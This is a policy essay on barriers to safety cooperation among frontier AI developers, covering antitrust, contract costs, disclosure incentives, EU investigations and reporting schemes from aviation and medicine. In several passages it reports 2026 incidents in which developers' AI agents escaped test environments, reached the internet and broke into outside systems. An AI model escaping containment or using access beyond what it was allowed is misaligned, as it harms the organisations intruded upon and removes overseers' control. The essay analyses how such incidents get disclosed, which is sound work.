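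The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. Altman added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

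Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, hoping to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the public exchange on 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement to develop AI more slowly than the companies would have under competition, and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The Supreme Court has long held that competitors may do this together.

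The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. Courts have sometimes inferred one when a company proposed a common plan and its competitors then followed it, knowing that the others had received the same proposal. But four executives praising an idea on the same day is weak evidence that they committed their companies to anything, and in his essay Amodei treats the coordination as something still to be arranged. The plaintiffs also have to show that they received less for their money because of the agreement, which is hard when new models keep coming out. No court appears to have ruled on the case as of early December 2026.

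Meta was not among the defendants. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had declined to join the slowdown, citing liability and competition. Constantin (2026) points out in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that the plaintiffs make much the same argument against his rivals.

Officials were hostile to an exemption even before the lawsuit. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established ones collude. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls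 AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the requested exemption as broad, though Amodei had called it narrow.

Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed a formal exemption, though many welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that Congress would write a single rule for every situation and get it wrong.

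Some critics doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that companies can share safety information without colluding. She worries that a cartel would escape the pressure of liability, which pushes each company to make safer products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offers another way to structure safety talks.

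Teachout is probably right that sharing safety information is legal, but the cost of defending that conduct can still deter a company from it. Her argument is strongest against joint delays. If all the developers agree on how careful to be and one developer's model then causes a disaster, each can tell a jury that it followed the industry's rules.

The dispute has probably made safety measures that require little of developers harder to arrange, because people now associate "antitrust exemption" with a slowdown. The Schiff–Banks bill could cause the same confusion because it puts warnings and joint delays in one section. Separating them would give the information-sharing part a better chance. The administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against model copying, so it isn't opposed to every form of cooperation.

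In his November follow-up, Amodei discussed legislation that would limit the pace of development and listed steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. Neither approach requires an agreement between competitors.

### European law

Developers that sell in Europe also have to follow Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements that restrict competition. An American exemption wouldn't protect them there. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

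European law is more flexible than American law in that companies can, in principle, justify any kind of agreement. The agreement must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough competition in the market. A separate regulation exempts many joint research projects, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25 per cent or less, which may rule out the largest developers. On standards, the Commission's guidelines favour open participation, transparent procedures and fair access to the finished standard.

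Developers can also cooperate through the EU's codes of practice, whose signatories already meet under the Commission's supervision. The Commission would find it hard to justify fining companies for developing the common watermark format that its own code encourages, although taking part doesn't give them immunity from antitrust law.

### How much antitrust explains

Just Security calls antitrust fears a central reason that developers don't cooperate more on safety. It reports that employees of leading developers often say so in private, and that company lawyers won't let technical staff directly contact their counterparts at other developers. Small developers have less legal help, so they may hold back more.

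The most specific evidence is 2026 testimony on model copying by Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. He said the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify copying, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He estimated the American lead over foreign models at four to six months, down from between twelve and eighteen, and blamed copying for part of the decline.

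Yet press reports in April 2026 said leading American developers were already sharing information about copying. Both accounts could be true if the companies were exchanging signs of copying but hadn't discussed a joint response. In that case, antitrust law had limited what they discussed but hadn't stopped them from sharing information.

Antitrust law also roughly distinguishes between these two activities. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to tell each other about contractors who obtained cement by fraud. Developers could similarly warn each other about accounts that appear to be copying a model, while each decides for itself whether to block them. An agreement to block the same customers would look more like a boycott. So Meserole's members had reason to be careful about countermeasures, but probably little reason to avoid discussing how to recognise the problem.

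No agency appears to have taken action against AI developers for exchanging genuine safety information. The September lawsuit is about an alleged slowdown, and the smog and diesel cases were about companies that agreed to hold back better technology. The absence of cases is weak evidence that sharing is legally safe, because companies share so little, but the agencies also said clearly in 2014 that they didn't object to sharing information about cyberattacks.

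Developers have also cooperated when they wanted to. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption, a few months after the agencies had withdrawn their guidelines. The Forum's members exchange jailbreaks. Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from issuing a public warning, as Anthropic did with its advice to outside testers. It also had no bearing on whether OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June that their agents were getting out.

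Rivalry probably discourages cooperation at least as much as antitrust law does. Hoffman (2026) argues in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that technology executives are too competitive to form a cartel. If so, they may also be too competitive to help each other for free, and no antitrust exemption will change that.

Antitrust law therefore explains well why there have been no joint delays and why developers are cautious about acting together against copying. It also explains some of the time they spent negotiating their information-sharing agreement. It does little to explain why watermarks spread slowly or why nobody sent the warnings in 2026.

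Companies may also overstate the legal risk because it gives them a respectable reason to refuse. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, whom Senator Adam Schiff's office quotes in support of the bill, says that once companies can coordinate without legal risk "they lose the excuse for staying silent". An organiser can test this without waiting for Congress by asking a reluctant developer which part of the plan its lawyers object to and whether it would sign a version without that part. A company that is really worried about antitrust law should be able to answer both questions.

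## Lowering the cost of reaching an agreement

Even when its lawyers have no objections left, a developer still has to agree on a text with its rivals and set up a working channel. This is slow partly because it is rarely anyone's main job.

### The stages of an agreement

The first task is to find the right person at the other company, who is often not its public representative. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), most of the Forum's board members lead policy or public affairs at their companies. They can commit a company to a principle, but they don't handle security alerts.

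Researchers on both sides then decide what to share. Contract lawyers settle who may see it, how long the recipient may keep it, and who owns a test that one company builds from another's jailbreaks. Other lawyers check the plan against antitrust law and export controls. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if nothing leaves the building. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asked Congress for clear guidance on both bodies of law. Engineers then build the channel, and somebody has to maintain it and replace contacts who change jobs.

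The hours below are guesses for one company making its first agreement.

| Stage | Who does the work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right counterpart | Policy and security staff | 20 |
| Defining the scope | Safety researchers | 100 |
| Confidentiality and intellectual property | Contract lawyers | 120 |
| Legal sign-off | Antitrust and export lawyers | 80 |
| Technical integration | Security engineers | 300 |
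| Upkeep, each year | The company's contact person | 200 |

At $1,000 an hour, the 200 hours of legal work cost $200,000. The other 620 hours would hardly matter to a security team of 100, but they would take up about a sixth of a two-person team's working year.

Small companies are also less likely to have antitrust lawyers. When the American agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration in 2024, they advised businesses to review the statutes and case law themselves. Ashton (2026), an analyst at the American Action Forum, objects that many firms lack the expertise. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) argues that start-ups often depend on collaboration to enter a market and grow, and asks for guidance that is simple to apply. The firm has a financial interest because it invests in start-ups, but its point is hard to dispute.

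### Why the Forum's agreement took twenty months

The Frontier Model Forum received its mandate to set up information-sharing in July 2023, before it had much of an organisation. Its *Our purpose* lists a charter, governance and funding among the things its founders still had to arrange. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) announced the first executive director, Chris Meserole, on 25 October. He was still assembling a team at the end of the year, according to the Forum's *Year in Review* (2023).

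The Forum announced the signed agreement on 28 March 2025 and said that work on scope and legal protections had taken "the past year", so the work began around March 2024, eight months after the mandate. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, which meant that six legal departments had to accept the text instead of four. The Forum's August 2024 update describes five lines of work on subjects such as biology and security, but no agreement to share information.

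In February 2026 the Forum reported that, after the members signed, it had spent another year designing and setting up the protocols for sharing information. Members had exchanged information by then, but the Forum didn't say when they first did so.

So roughly eight of the twenty months went to building an organisation and twelve to negotiation. The Forum's documents don't show how much of the twelve months went to scope and how much to legal protection, or how much of the time people spent waiting for replies.

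Other industries have taken about as long as the Forum's twenty months. In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive that encouraged industries to set up centres for sharing information on threats to their computer systems. American banks opened theirs seventeen months later, in October 1999. Carmakers announced plans for a similar centre in July 2014, formed it in August 2015 and had it running in January 2016, eighteen months after the announcement. Both industries were dealing with ordinary cyberattacks, which security staff already knew how to describe, while the Forum had to define new categories such as dangerous model capabilities.

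AI developers can agree much faster when they have to commit to less. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed ten principles for responsible AI, about two months after negotiations began at the invitation of King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that a non-profit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted the text. A neutral drafter probably helped, but broad principles also don't require companies to share lists of jailbreaks with their rivals.

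Even an ordinary delay can be expensive. In the earlier example of six developers, full adoption was worth about $13 million a year to the group, or $1.1 million a month, and the friction that blocked it cost $500,000. Those developers should be willing to pay twice as much for legal work if that gets the agreement signed a month sooner.

### Separate contracts or a hub

If every pair of companies signs its own contract, *n* companies need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 contracts, which is 15 for six companies and 45 for ten. With a hub, each company signs only once.

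Suppose signing a contract costs each company $200,000 in legal work, whether the other party is a rival or a hub. If six companies all sign with each other, they need 15 contracts, which cost $6 million in total because both sides pay. Ten companies need 45 contracts, which cost $18 million. If each company signs only with a hub, the total is $1.2 million for six companies and $2 million for ten.

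But a hub also charges fees. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and administration took between 35 and 42 per cent of its spending. Members have to commit to at least three years, and at $3 million a year that adds $9 million to the hub's cost. In millions of dollars, the hub is cheaper than separate contracts if

0.2*n*(*n* − 1) > 0.2*n* + 9

which requires at least eight companies. With six, separate contracts are about $4 million cheaper.

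This comparison is unfair to the Forum, which also writes guidance and manages research grants. If information-sharing accounts for a fifth of its budget, the hub is cheaper than separate contracts once five or more companies take part. But companies that sign separately can reuse a standard contract. If that cuts each side's legal bill to $20,000 per contract, even ten companies would pay $1.8 million for all 45 contracts, no more than a fifth of the Forum's budget over the three years.

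For six developers, the savings in legal fees therefore don't justify a hub. A better reason to pay for one is that its staff can do things that pairs of companies can't, such as removing a sender's name or noticing that three members have reported the same fault.

The fees are a bigger problem for small companies. If the Forum's 2025 revenue came equally from its six members, each would pay $500,000 a year, or $1.5 million over the three years. The Forum could let small developers sign the information-sharing agreement without becoming full members. This looks feasible because Meserole describes the agreement as a "side agreement", and the Forum already plans to try sharing information with outsiders.

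Another solution is to charge different fees for different levels of membership. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open standards for AI agents, has Gold, Silver and Associate levels, and had 305 members less than a year after its launch in December 2025. But it publishes its standards, and a group that exchanges secrets can't grow that large safely. If each member independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a given warning, the chance of a leak is about 6 per cent with six members and 95 per cent with 305.

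### The pull of the least willing member

A hub can also weaken an agreement. Suppose each developer has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a clause, such as one covering faults in test environments. If all six have to accept it, the clause has a 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, chance of surviving. With ten developers, the chance is 35 per cent. If the six sign separate contracts in pairs instead, each pair has an 81 per cent chance of including the clause, so on average about 12 of the 15 contracts will have it.

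In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls the scope of its agreement "deliberately narrow". It argues that this lets it bring together the teams that work on the problem and keeps members willing to take part. The reasoning is sensible, but the agreement would probably have been narrow anyway, because it had to satisfy six legal departments.

Members can avoid much of this problem by limiting the main text to terms everyone accepts and putting other terms in optional annexes. Four developers that want to share information about faults in test environments could sign an annex on that subject, and the other two could join later.

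Hubs can also be slow to decide, because members have to meet and consult their own management. A hub's staff should be able to forward an urgent warning without asking the board.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI shows how an agreement can stall when the least willing party has too much influence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays The Information's report that this plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. Stan adds that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration, so the two executives' opposition may not be the only cause.

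### Tools that save time

Naming contact people takes the least effort of any tool, and every group should start with it. The Forum warns that information may not reach the people who need it if nobody is assigned to receive it. Each developer could give its rivals one address that somebody watches day and night. Setting this up takes an afternoon and doesn't require a contract, and a test message every few months will show whether anyone still reads what is sent there.

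Knowing whom to contact can help a lot, as it does in the software industry. Software makers commonly publish a contact for security flaws, and researchers follow an established procedure for reporting them privately so that the maker can fix them first. In July, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its package server the day after discovering the takeover. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a similar process through which AI developers would tell each other about serious risks and how to reduce them.

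Lawyers can review and approve a type of information once, and engineers can then send anything of that type without asking. This helps when messages are frequent, similar and urgent. If a developer sends 50 warnings a year and each would otherwise need three hours of a lawyer's time, advance approval saves $150,000 a year and probably a few days on every warning. It works badly for events nobody foresaw, like the open internet connections of 2026, so the company also needs a lawyer on call who will answer within a day.

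A standard contract suits deals that differ only in their details. American universities used to negotiate a separate agreement each time one scientist sent another a cell line or similar material. In 1995 the National Institutes of Health published a standard agreement that an institution signs once. Its scientists can then exchange material with any other signatory using a short letter.

Developers could handle cross-testing in the same way. The standard contract would cover permission to test, data storage and the right to correct errors, and a one-page letter would name the models, staff and dates. OpenAI and Anthropic could give the others a starting point by publishing the contract they abandoned in 2026, without its confidential parts. A standard contract would suit released models best. Lawyers would probably want to negotiate each test of an unreleased model, at least at first. The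 International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may explain why joint testing of such models is limited.

A neutral secretariat is worth its fees when a group has more than a few members, or when its members don't want to send embarrassing news directly to a rival. Using an existing one is usually faster than creating another. Meserole makes this argument to Congress, and although he runs one of the existing channels, some evidence supports him. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly used the Forum when they began sharing signs of model copying in 2026, so they didn't have to create a new body first.

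Starting with two or three companies works if the measure is useful to them even when nobody else joins. Cross-testing is clearly useful to even two companies, but a common watermark format needs wide adoption to be useful.

The founders should write the rules for joining into the first contract. Otherwise each newcomer may reopen the text, and the founders may be tempted to keep competitors out. A simple rule would let any developer join by signing one page accepting the existing terms, with changes considered once a year. The founders of the Standards Authority had not settled its membership rules by late September. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments but might have to meet the standards later, so they would have good reason to complain if they had no say in writing those standards.

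Software can also make following the rules easier than breaking them. A reporting form can leave out fields for prices or launch dates, attach the handling label automatically and delete the record when the agreed period ends. If cross-tests ran on the tested company's own machines, the tester would have little data to delete. Building such software is expensive for two companies that exchange three messages a year but makes sense for a group that exchanges hundreds.

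### Whether AI agents are lowering these costs

AI agents clearly reduce the labor needed to find out what happened. Spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude examined for Anthropic would have taken people about 770,000 hours, or more than 400 working years. But agents also make mistakes, as Anthropic's first review showed.

Meserole told Congress that agents can sort through large volumes of security alerts and pick out the most serious threats. He gave no figures for the time saved. Agents could also increase the volume, because a company that can write a report in seconds may send far more of them. Meserole advises the people who run sharing channels to favour information that recipients can act on, which matters more as reports become easier to write.

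There is less reason to expect AI to speed up negotiations. Current models can draft a confidentiality clause or compare two versions of a contract, but no developer appears to have published how much time this saves in reaching an agreement with a rival. If drafting took up a fifth of the Forum's twelve months of negotiation, an AI that drafted instantly would have saved less than two and a half months. The companies would still have had to decide what they were willing to share and get approval from a senior person at each company.

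Redaction is a good job for an agent as long as a person checks the result. Suppose a report contains ten sensitive details and the agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 per cent, so a company that sends 50 reports a year would leak something two or three times a year. A person who spent ten minutes checking each report would probably catch most of these mistakes, and the checks would take just over eight hours a year.

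## Handling what cooperation reveals about a company

Companies have four separate worries about what cooperation reveals, and a remedy for one often doesn't address the others. Redaction, for example, can keep a customer's name or a trade secret out of a report, but the other developers still learn that something went wrong.

A company may fear that disclosing a failure will make it look unsafe, since customers, recruits and investors who read about the failure may prefer a developer that has published nothing. A measure can also put customers off for reasons that have little to do with safety, as OpenAI's watermark survey suggested.

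A company may also fear that its incident reports will help rivals. If it reports that a model escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, they learn how well the model can hack. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) calls information proprietary if releasing it could change a firm's future earnings. Most incident reports contain some proprietary information, but a company can usually remove it. For example, the fact that a test machine could reach the internet is useful to a rival's security staff but nearly useless to its product team.

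Lawyers worry that what a company reports could be used against it in court. If a company writes "we saw agents reach the internet in May", a plaintiff can use the sentence to show that it knew about the problem. American courts don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because otherwise companies might put off the repairs. But courts have generally not extended this protection to the internal investigation that led to the repair. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that reports can be premature and unreliable if the deadline requires a company to give the cause before it has found it. A law could help by letting companies correct a first notice without the correction counting as an admission.

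Finally, a company may expect critics to dismiss its disclosures as publicity, since announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it. The best defence is to publish findings that outsiders can check or that don't flatter the company. For example, Anthropic's 2025 report that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than its own Opus 4 on most measures is hard to call marketing.

### Why silence should look like bad news

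Economists have an argument that fear of looking unsafe shouldn't keep companies quiet for long. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can stay silent but can't lie. A buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because if it held three apples, the seller would have said "at least three".

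The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose four developers score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a test, and everyone knows they have taken it. If none publishes, customers assume each scored the average, 60, so the developers with 90 and 70 can do better by publishing. The average of the other two is 40, so the one with 50 publishes as well, and everyone can work out that the last one did worse. Economists call this unravelling.

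*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman hides is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. But this holds only if communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

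AI incidents often fail the second condition. A developer that reports no incidents may have had none, may not have looked, or may be hiding some. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter's *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology* explains that Dye's 1985 paper handled this case by assuming that a manager might have no information. Managers then disclose good news and withhold bad news. Outsiders can't conclude that every silent manager has the worst news, because some have no information and can't prove it.

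A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose that scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, that there is a probability *q* that a developer never ran the test, and that each developer wants outsiders to think its score is as high as possible. A developer that ran the test will publish its score if it is above

*t* = 100√*q* / (1 + √*q*)

If *q* is 50 per cent, *t* is about 41, so developers with lower scores can withhold them and be mistaken for developers that never ran the test. If *q* is 10 per cent, *t* falls to 24, and if *q* is 1 per cent, it falls to 9. An organiser can therefore get more results published by having each developer confirm that it ran the test, without requiring anyone to publish a score.

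Developers may avoid running a test if they have to publish the result. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) presents a model in which firms gather more information about their products' risks when they can withhold bad results. A duty to publish can therefore leave the public with less information, unless it comes with a duty to test. In the model, firms gather the same amount of information with or without a duty to publish if they are strictly liable, meaning they pay for the harm their products cause even if they were not careless.

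People also seem to be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports an experiment with 324 people. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate, so in theory anyone with a 2 or more should have revealed it. About 95 per cent of players with a 4 or 5 did, but most of those with a 2 stayed silent. They earned more by doing so, because the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers.

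Over 45 rounds, behaviour came to match the theory only in a version of the experiment where players swapped roles at random and saw the true number after every round. Swapping roles wasn't enough by itself, and neither was telling players late in the session how often people had disclosed each number. The public gets very little such feedback about AI developers, since it seldom finds out what a silent company withheld.

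A company's silence isn't always a bad sign. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, cite research on restaurants in which the highest-rated ones didn't disclose their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones did, to stand out from worse competitors. Bond and Zeng themselves argue that firms stay silent because they often don't know what their audience wants. A long list of incidents may look like careful monitoring to a safety researcher but like a dangerous product to a customer. In their model, firms disclose less when they have to tell everyone at once, which is a good reason to let developers send each other warnings that they wouldn't put on their websites.

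### When the more careful company looks worse

Suppose company A has 10 incidents in a year and detects 8 of them, while company B has 20 and detects 4. Both honestly report every incident they detect. A reader who compares only the reports will prefer B, which had twice as many incidents as A and missed 16 of them.

A reader who knows the detection rates can correct this by dividing the number of reports by the rate. That gives 8/0.8 = 10 incidents for A and 4/0.2 = 20 for B.

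Neither company will know its own detection rate exactly, but an auditor can estimate it by planting harmless fake incidents in the records. Suppose the auditor plants 50 at each company, and A finds 40 while B finds 10. B's true detection rate is then probably between 11 and 33 per cent, which implies about 12 to 36 real incidents. The same calculation gives 9 to 12 for A. Both ranges ignore luck in how many real incidents each company caught. The fakes also have to be about as hard to spot as real incidents, because easier ones would make both companies look better than they are.

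An outside reviewer can also search the same records independently. If the reviewer finds five incidents at B and B had reported only one of them, B seems to catch about one in five, which again suggests a total of 20. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate is fragile with numbers this small, since it would halve if B had reported two of the five instead of one. It will also be too low if the reviewer and the company tend to miss the same subtle cases.

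Readers need to know how much testing each company did as well as how many incidents it found. If company A found 10 incidents in four million test runs and company B found 20 in one million, A had 2.5 incidents per million runs and B had 20. An incident report should therefore give the number of test runs, the share the company searched, how it searched them and what it counted as an incident.

If a regulator fined companies for each reported incident, Company A would pay twice as much as Company B. Company A could halve its fines by halving its detection rate, and nobody outside the company would notice.

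### How much investors punish disclosure

The closest evidence on penalties comes from companies that announced security breaches. Researchers compare a company's share price before and after the news, a method called an event study.

*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 reports that 36 American companies filed under a 2023 rule requiring them to disclose serious cyber incidents. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07 per cent between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by an average of 7.49 per cent, while those in larger companies rose by 0.43 per cent. Block didn't adjust for overall market movements, so some of the change may be unrelated to the incidents.

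*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, covers incidents from 2012 to 2022 and finds an average share-price fall of 0.89 per cent after adjusting for market movements. The fall looked statistically significant until the analysis allowed for share prices becoming more volatile around an incident and for the prices of similar companies moving together. Data breaches still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3 per cent, or $1.9 billion, and companies in the health sector lost 5.2 per cent.

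The effect may also be brief. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* describes the market's reaction to a company's first announced hack as short-lived, although the attacks affected company policies for up to five years.

None of these studies separates the harm of the incident from the harm of announcing it. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) comes closer by comparing attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent after the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6 per cent in the month when a withheld attack came to light. If we take these figures at face value, a company that cares only about its share price should disclose an attack if it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 19 per cent (0.7/3.6).

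That is probably too favourable to disclosure, because companies are more likely to hide their worst attacks, which would have lowered the price more whether or not they were disclosed. Amir and his co-authors conclude that companies under-report attacks, and suggest that regulators consider stricter disclosure rules.

It's unclear how far these findings apply to AI developers, because the studies mostly cover companies attacked by outsiders, whereas in 2026 the developers' own models carried out the attacks. The results for large companies suggest that a frontier developer has less to fear from investors than a small developer does, but they don't cover how regulators would react.

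### Should regulators act on what companies disclose?

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. Officially, the Commission said only that it had asked the two companies for information and was assessing their replies.

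The AI Office sent those requests in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. A cautious corporate lawyer would have predicted roughly this outcome. The reports don't mention an investigation of Google or Meta, whose models also broke into outside systems.

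The Commission may not have the power to fine anyone over these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were disputing whether the AI Act covered them, given its exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission has good reasons to investigate. Its investigation would concern the break-ins themselves, and a company shouldn't escape responsibility for one by being first to write about it. Investigators can demand records that no company would volunteer and check whether the published account is complete. If every disclosure brought immunity, developers could be careless about containment and confess whenever something went wrong.

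The case against fining the two companies that published detailed accounts is that, if quieter companies aren't fined, an engineer at another developer who finds an old break-in will have a harder time persuading the legal department to announce it. This would do the most harm when nobody else would have discovered the incident.

Punishing OpenAI would probably deter few disclosures, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion into its systems and OpenAI had little chance of keeping the matter quiet. Punishing Anthropic just as hard could deter many, because most of the organisations in its first report learned of the break-ins only from Anthropic.

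The Commission could investigate both companies and still make disclosure worthwhile. Suppose it fined companies 0.5 per cent of sales for a failure that they reported promptly and 3 per cent for one that they hid. A company that cared only about fines would report if it thought the chance of discovery was above one in six (0.5/3). If the fine were 3 per cent either way, it would gain nothing by reporting. The Commission already rewards companies that report cartels, which is why Daimler paid nothing in the AdBlue case. It should also put the same questions to Google and Meta, so that companies can't avoid scrutiny by publishing less.

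### Protections from aviation and medicine

Other industries have tried to get people to report mistakes by limiting the consequences they face afterwards. Each of these protections also takes something away from the public.

| Protection | Worry it eases most | Main weakness | What the public gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Punishment by the regulator | Can't show how common a problem is | The names of the crew and airline |
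| Patient Safety Act | Use of candid analysis in lawsuits | Courts disagree about its limits | The hospital's own account of its errors |
| Anonymised pooling | Looking worse than rivals | Hard to hide anyone in a small group | Knowing which company to avoid |
| Simultaneous publication | Being the only one in the news | The slowest company can hold up the rest | Some time |

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

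The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what happened. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then remove the part of the form with the reporter's name and send it back, stamped with the date. They alert the industry to urgent hazards and put many of the anonymous reports in a public database.

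The date stamp can spare a pilot a penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must be unintentional, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, so the public still gets a full investigation after a crash.

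People have sent NASA around two million reports, which is good evidence that they trust it. It is much harder to show how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying also became safer for many other reasons. NASA warns against using the reports to measure how often something happens, for the same reason that nobody should compare A and B by raw counts.

The aviation system protects individuals, and a pilot who files a report is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of others. A similar body for AI could take reports from engineers, who are more likely to fear their employer than a regulator. It would need a law against retaliation, since AI engineers have no licence that a regulator could agree not to suspend. Extending the waiver of penalties to whole companies would harm the public far more, because the developer decides how much to spend on containment and fines are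 meant to influence that decision.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects institutions more directly. An American hospital can send its analysis of an error to a listed patient safety organisation, which studies reports from many hospitals and advises them. In most cases, plaintiffs can't then obtain the analysis or use it in court. They can still get the patient's medical records and question witnesses, because the Act protects the hospital's analysis but not the underlying facts.

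Federal inspectors found in 2019 that a little over half of general hospitals in the Medicare programme worked with such an organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. That is a decent result for a voluntary scheme, but it took fourteen years, and the national database meant to combine the reports had only just begun to publish. The protection is also less certain than hospitals had hoped. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that the Act didn't override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of medical errors.

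AI developers could use the same division between facts and opinions. Courts and regulators would keep full access to logs, transcripts and the dates on which staff raised alarms, but the company's frank discussion of causes, written for other developers, could not be used in lawsuits. The law would have to stop companies from sending every awkward document to the exchange just to make it confidential. Victims would still lose something, because a company's own explanation is often the easiest way to understand its logs.

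### Pooling reports and publishing together

Anonymised pooling doesn't need a new law. The Frontier Model Forum could collect each member's incident count and publish only the total. Outsiders couldn't tell how many incidents each member had reported. A member could subtract its own count from the total, but that would give it only the combined count of the others. In a group of two, this would be the other member's exact count.

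A total shows whether the industry is getting safer, but customers can't use it to choose a developer, and careful companies get no credit. Giving each company's figures to an auditor or a regulator could partly fix this, since they could act if one company accounted for most of the total.

Simultaneous publication leaves each company's name on its figures. The developers agree on a form and a date, and all publish that day, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their test results in 2025. No company is singled out in the news, and readers see immediately that its rivals have incidents too. If the form asks for detection rates and numbers of runs, readers can also avoid mistakenly preferring B.

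Agreeing on a date in advance also helps with the problem that Dye identified. Once a developer has promised to search its records and publish a figure on 1 March, even if the figure is zero, nobody will assume that silence on 2 March means it had nothing to report. A developer with terrible figures can refuse to make the promise, but it has to decide before it or its rivals know the results.

The publication date has to be fixed, because a company that dislikes its figures will always want to delay. Each member should also be free to publish earlier, partly because an agreement to hold back safety news would look bad to an antitrust regulator. Organisations that a model has broken into should be told immediately, because they need to change their passwords the same day.

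## Learning from safety consortia in other industries

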